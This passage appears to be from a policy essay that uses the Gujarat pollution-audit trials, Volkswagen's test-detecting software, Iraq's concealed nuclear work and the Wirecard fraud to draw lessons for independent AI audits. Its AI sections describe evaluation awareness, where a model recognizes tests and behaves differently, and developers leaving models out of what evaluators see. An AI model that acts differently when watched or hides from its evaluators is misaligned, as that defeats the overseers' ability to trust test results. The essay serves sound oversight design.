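- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Near the end of the two-year trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56 percent were. The auditors' figures for airborne particles were especially suspicious, because 73 percent fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' figures. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

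Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, which made passing results much more reliable. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that did not exist, about 34 percent of passing readings were really violations under the old system, compared with about 8 percent under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from incentives, not just from hiring more honest auditors. The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

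The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit faced little risk from an honest report.

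In 2012 the board approved a reform based on the trial, and it carried the reform out in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they still list audits assigned by a project's owner among auditors' duties.

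AI developers currently choose their outside evaluators, which creates a conflict of interest. Gujarat's old system had safeguards against the same conflict, including a limit of three consecutive years with one factory and the threat of losing certification, but auditors still filed false reports. Random assignment would be difficult in AI because few organizations can do the work, while 42 audit firms took part in the trial's first year. Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a fifth of the first team's tests, chosen without the knowledge of the developer or the first team.

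### Cars that recognized the test

American regulators approved new cars based largely on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests for years, and neither spot checks by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor the tests that manufacturers must run on customers' cars revealed a problem.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment, for about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens. When California's regulator tested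 the same two cars in its laboratory, one emitted about half the limit and the other about a third. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit on most routes, so faulty equipment or ordinary traffic could not easily explain the difference between the Volkswagens' road and laboratory results.

Volkswagen had installed software that recognized emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that the software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

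Volkswagen admitted to cheating sixteen months after the university's May 2014 report. It had first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, it confessed after the EPA and California demanded an explanation and made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without one. The admission covered only the smaller engines. In November 2015 the EPA accused the company of cheating with larger engines from the 2014 model year onward, and Volkswagen then disclosed that all its larger American diesels since 2009 had the software. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles.

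Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to a separate settlement worth billions. The prospect of large penalties had not stopped it from using the software for years, perhaps because it thought it was unlikely to be caught.

Within a week of its first accusation, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software and told manufacturers that it might use additional tests. The European Union was already working on road tests when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analyzed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, largely with data from members of the group preparing the new rules. Road tests became part of the approval of new European models in 2017.

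Volkswagen's emissions software is the closest parallel to evaluation awareness in AI models, because it recognized the laboratory test and the cars would have passed every rerun. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, and investigators could find it. A model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can reliably read such a rule from the model's weights.

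Real-world tests are also easier to arrange for cars than for AI models. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust on the road, but the developer holds most of the records of how people use an AI model. The GAO's covert tests of chatbots are probably the nearest equivalent to a road test, and they covered only released products.

### A nuclear program beside the inspectors

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors compared Iraq's records with the nuclear material at those sites and found no significant discrepancy, but Iraq was also running a secret weapons program. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) says that some of the work took place in buildings next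 to those the IAEA was inspecting. Checking the declared material more carefully would not have revealed the program.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on April 3, 1991, gave the IAEA much wider powers of inspection. The inspectors still needed to know where to look. According to the IAEA's account, the press had speculated about secret activities for years, but nobody had given the agency hard information. National governments held the little that existed, and they now gave the agency edited versions.

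Aerial and satellite images led inspectors to an army barracks where they hoped to find equipment that Iraq had removed from a site called Tarmiya. After Iraq obstructed them, the IAEA's director general joined a high-level mission to demand access. On July 7 Iraq issued its third declaration in three months, acknowledging that it had enriched uranium but calling the program peaceful. In September inspectors found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days to stop them from leaving with the papers. Documents were important in Iraq too, but the revealing ones were those the government had tried to hide.

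Mayhew (2023) writes that the discovery led to several steps to strengthen inspections, particularly their ability to give credible assurance that a country had no undeclared material or activities. PNNL, a US government laboratory, explains that the IAEA could introduce some measures under its existing agreements but needed a new legal instrument for others.

The result was the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report related research and manufacturing, even when no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can demand access to any place on a site with 24 hours' notice, or generally two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples from surfaces, soil and water, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

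The protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can refuse to join, although its refusal becomes more suspicious as more countries accept. The IAEA counted 46 approved agreements by mid-December 1999. By December 2021, 138 countries had put one into effect and another 14 had signed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Iraq's accounts were incomplete, as an AI developer's would be if they left out a model. An evaluator who may examine only the models a developer selects is in much the same position as the inspectors before 1991. The protocol suggests two remedies that depend on each other. Developers would have to declare all their internal models and large training runs, and inspectors would need the right to look beyond that list. Without that right, requiring a longer declaration would not stop a dishonest developer from leaving things out.

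### Letters about money that did not exist

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's main stock index, in 2018. It reported large cash balances that outside trustees supposedly held in Asian banks. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that, for more than three years, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about Wirecard's money there.

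People outside the audit had raised doubts much earlier. In January 2019, the Financial Times, with help from a former Wirecard lawyer, published allegations of accounting fraud at the company in Singapore. In response, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

Later that year Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. After six months, KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether much of the revenue from Wirecard's partner companies was genuine, partly because it had not received the necessary records. KPMG was more skeptical than the first firm and identified what was missing, but it could not determine whether the money existed.

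Wirecard claimed that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, was at two banks in the Philippines, and the banks could check that claim. Both said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents showing otherwise were forged. Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard announced the problem on June 18, 2020. Four days later it acknowledged that the money probably did not exist, and on June 25 it filed for insolvency.

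A 2021 German reform gave BaFin stronger powers to investigate companies' accounts, including the power to search premises. It also required listed companies to change auditors at least every ten years and increased auditors' liability for mistakes. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial addressed remains.

An AI auditor could repeat EY's mistake by accepting computing logs from a developer without asking the cloud provider for its own copy. The trustee's role shows that a source can look independent even though the company selected it. An auditor should therefore get the provider's contact details from somewhere other than the developer and have the provider send the records directly. This works less well for a company such as Google, which runs its own data centers and designs many of its own chips. For much of its computing,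 no outside organization could confirm the records, as the bank could have done for EY.

### More inspections with little effect

Checking reality more often does not necessarily help. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a second trial in Gujarat by the same four economists, this time of the government's own inspections. Of 960 factories, 481 were randomly assigned extra inspections, so that officials could not choose where to go. Each got at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections.

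Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that extra, randomly assigned inspections raised factories' compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. When officials chose, they inspected half the factories less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. That estimate comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits.

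The two trials are consistent with each other. In one, random assignment of auditors kept factories from choosing a lenient one, and random repeat checks kept auditors from knowing which readings someone would verify. In the other, random inspections mostly sent officials to factories where they had little to find.

An AI regulator oversees only a few large developers, so its main choice is which claims to check. Spending a larger budget on randomly chosen routine tests would probably confirm many harmless results. The regulator would do better to focus on passing scores close to a threshold and on matters employees have reported. It should still keep some random checks, because a developer that can predict what will be checked can keep its problems in areas that won't be. The officials in Gujarat also had poor information about which factories were polluting, and the researchers concluded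 that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### How far the comparison holds

Pollution, cash and uranium are easier to measure than many AI risks. Two technicians who sample the same chimney by the same method should get similar readings, and a bank either holds a deposit or does not. But two competent teams can get different scores on the same AI test, and some risks, such as loss of control, have no agreed measure. If a second team's result differed, a regulator often could not tell whether the first team had been dishonest, careless or less skilled. A bonus for matching results, like the one in Gujarat, might encourage both teams to use the same weak method.

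However, agreed measures can take time to develop. Regulators set a precise limit on nitrogen oxides from cars long before they required routine tests on the road. Claims about an AI company's conduct, such as when it tested a model, are already closer to claims about a bank balance than to risk estimates, because they concern specific facts.

Models also change much faster than factories or cars. Volkswagen used its software for so long that road tests in one year exposed a problem in cars going back to 2009. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic covered the models the company had on July 15, nearly four months earlier. An audit of one model can be out of date by the time the audit is published, so regulators may get more lasting value from checking how a company tests, approves and monitors its models.

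Volkswagen, Iraq and Wirecard are also famous because their documents were so misleading. They show that reviewers can miss a large deception for years, but they are not evidence that such deceptions are common. The Gujarat trial did measure a rate of false reports, but its sample was mostly textile factories in two regions, so it gives no basis for assuming that a third of AI developers' passing results are false.

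In all four cases, someone also had the power to make the organization respond. Gujarat's board could shut a factory, American regulators could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market, and the Security Council had imposed inspections on a defeated country. Wirecard's lenders could call in about €2 billion in loans if it failed to produce audited accounts. The European AI Office has some comparable power over AI developers, but embedded evaluators have none.
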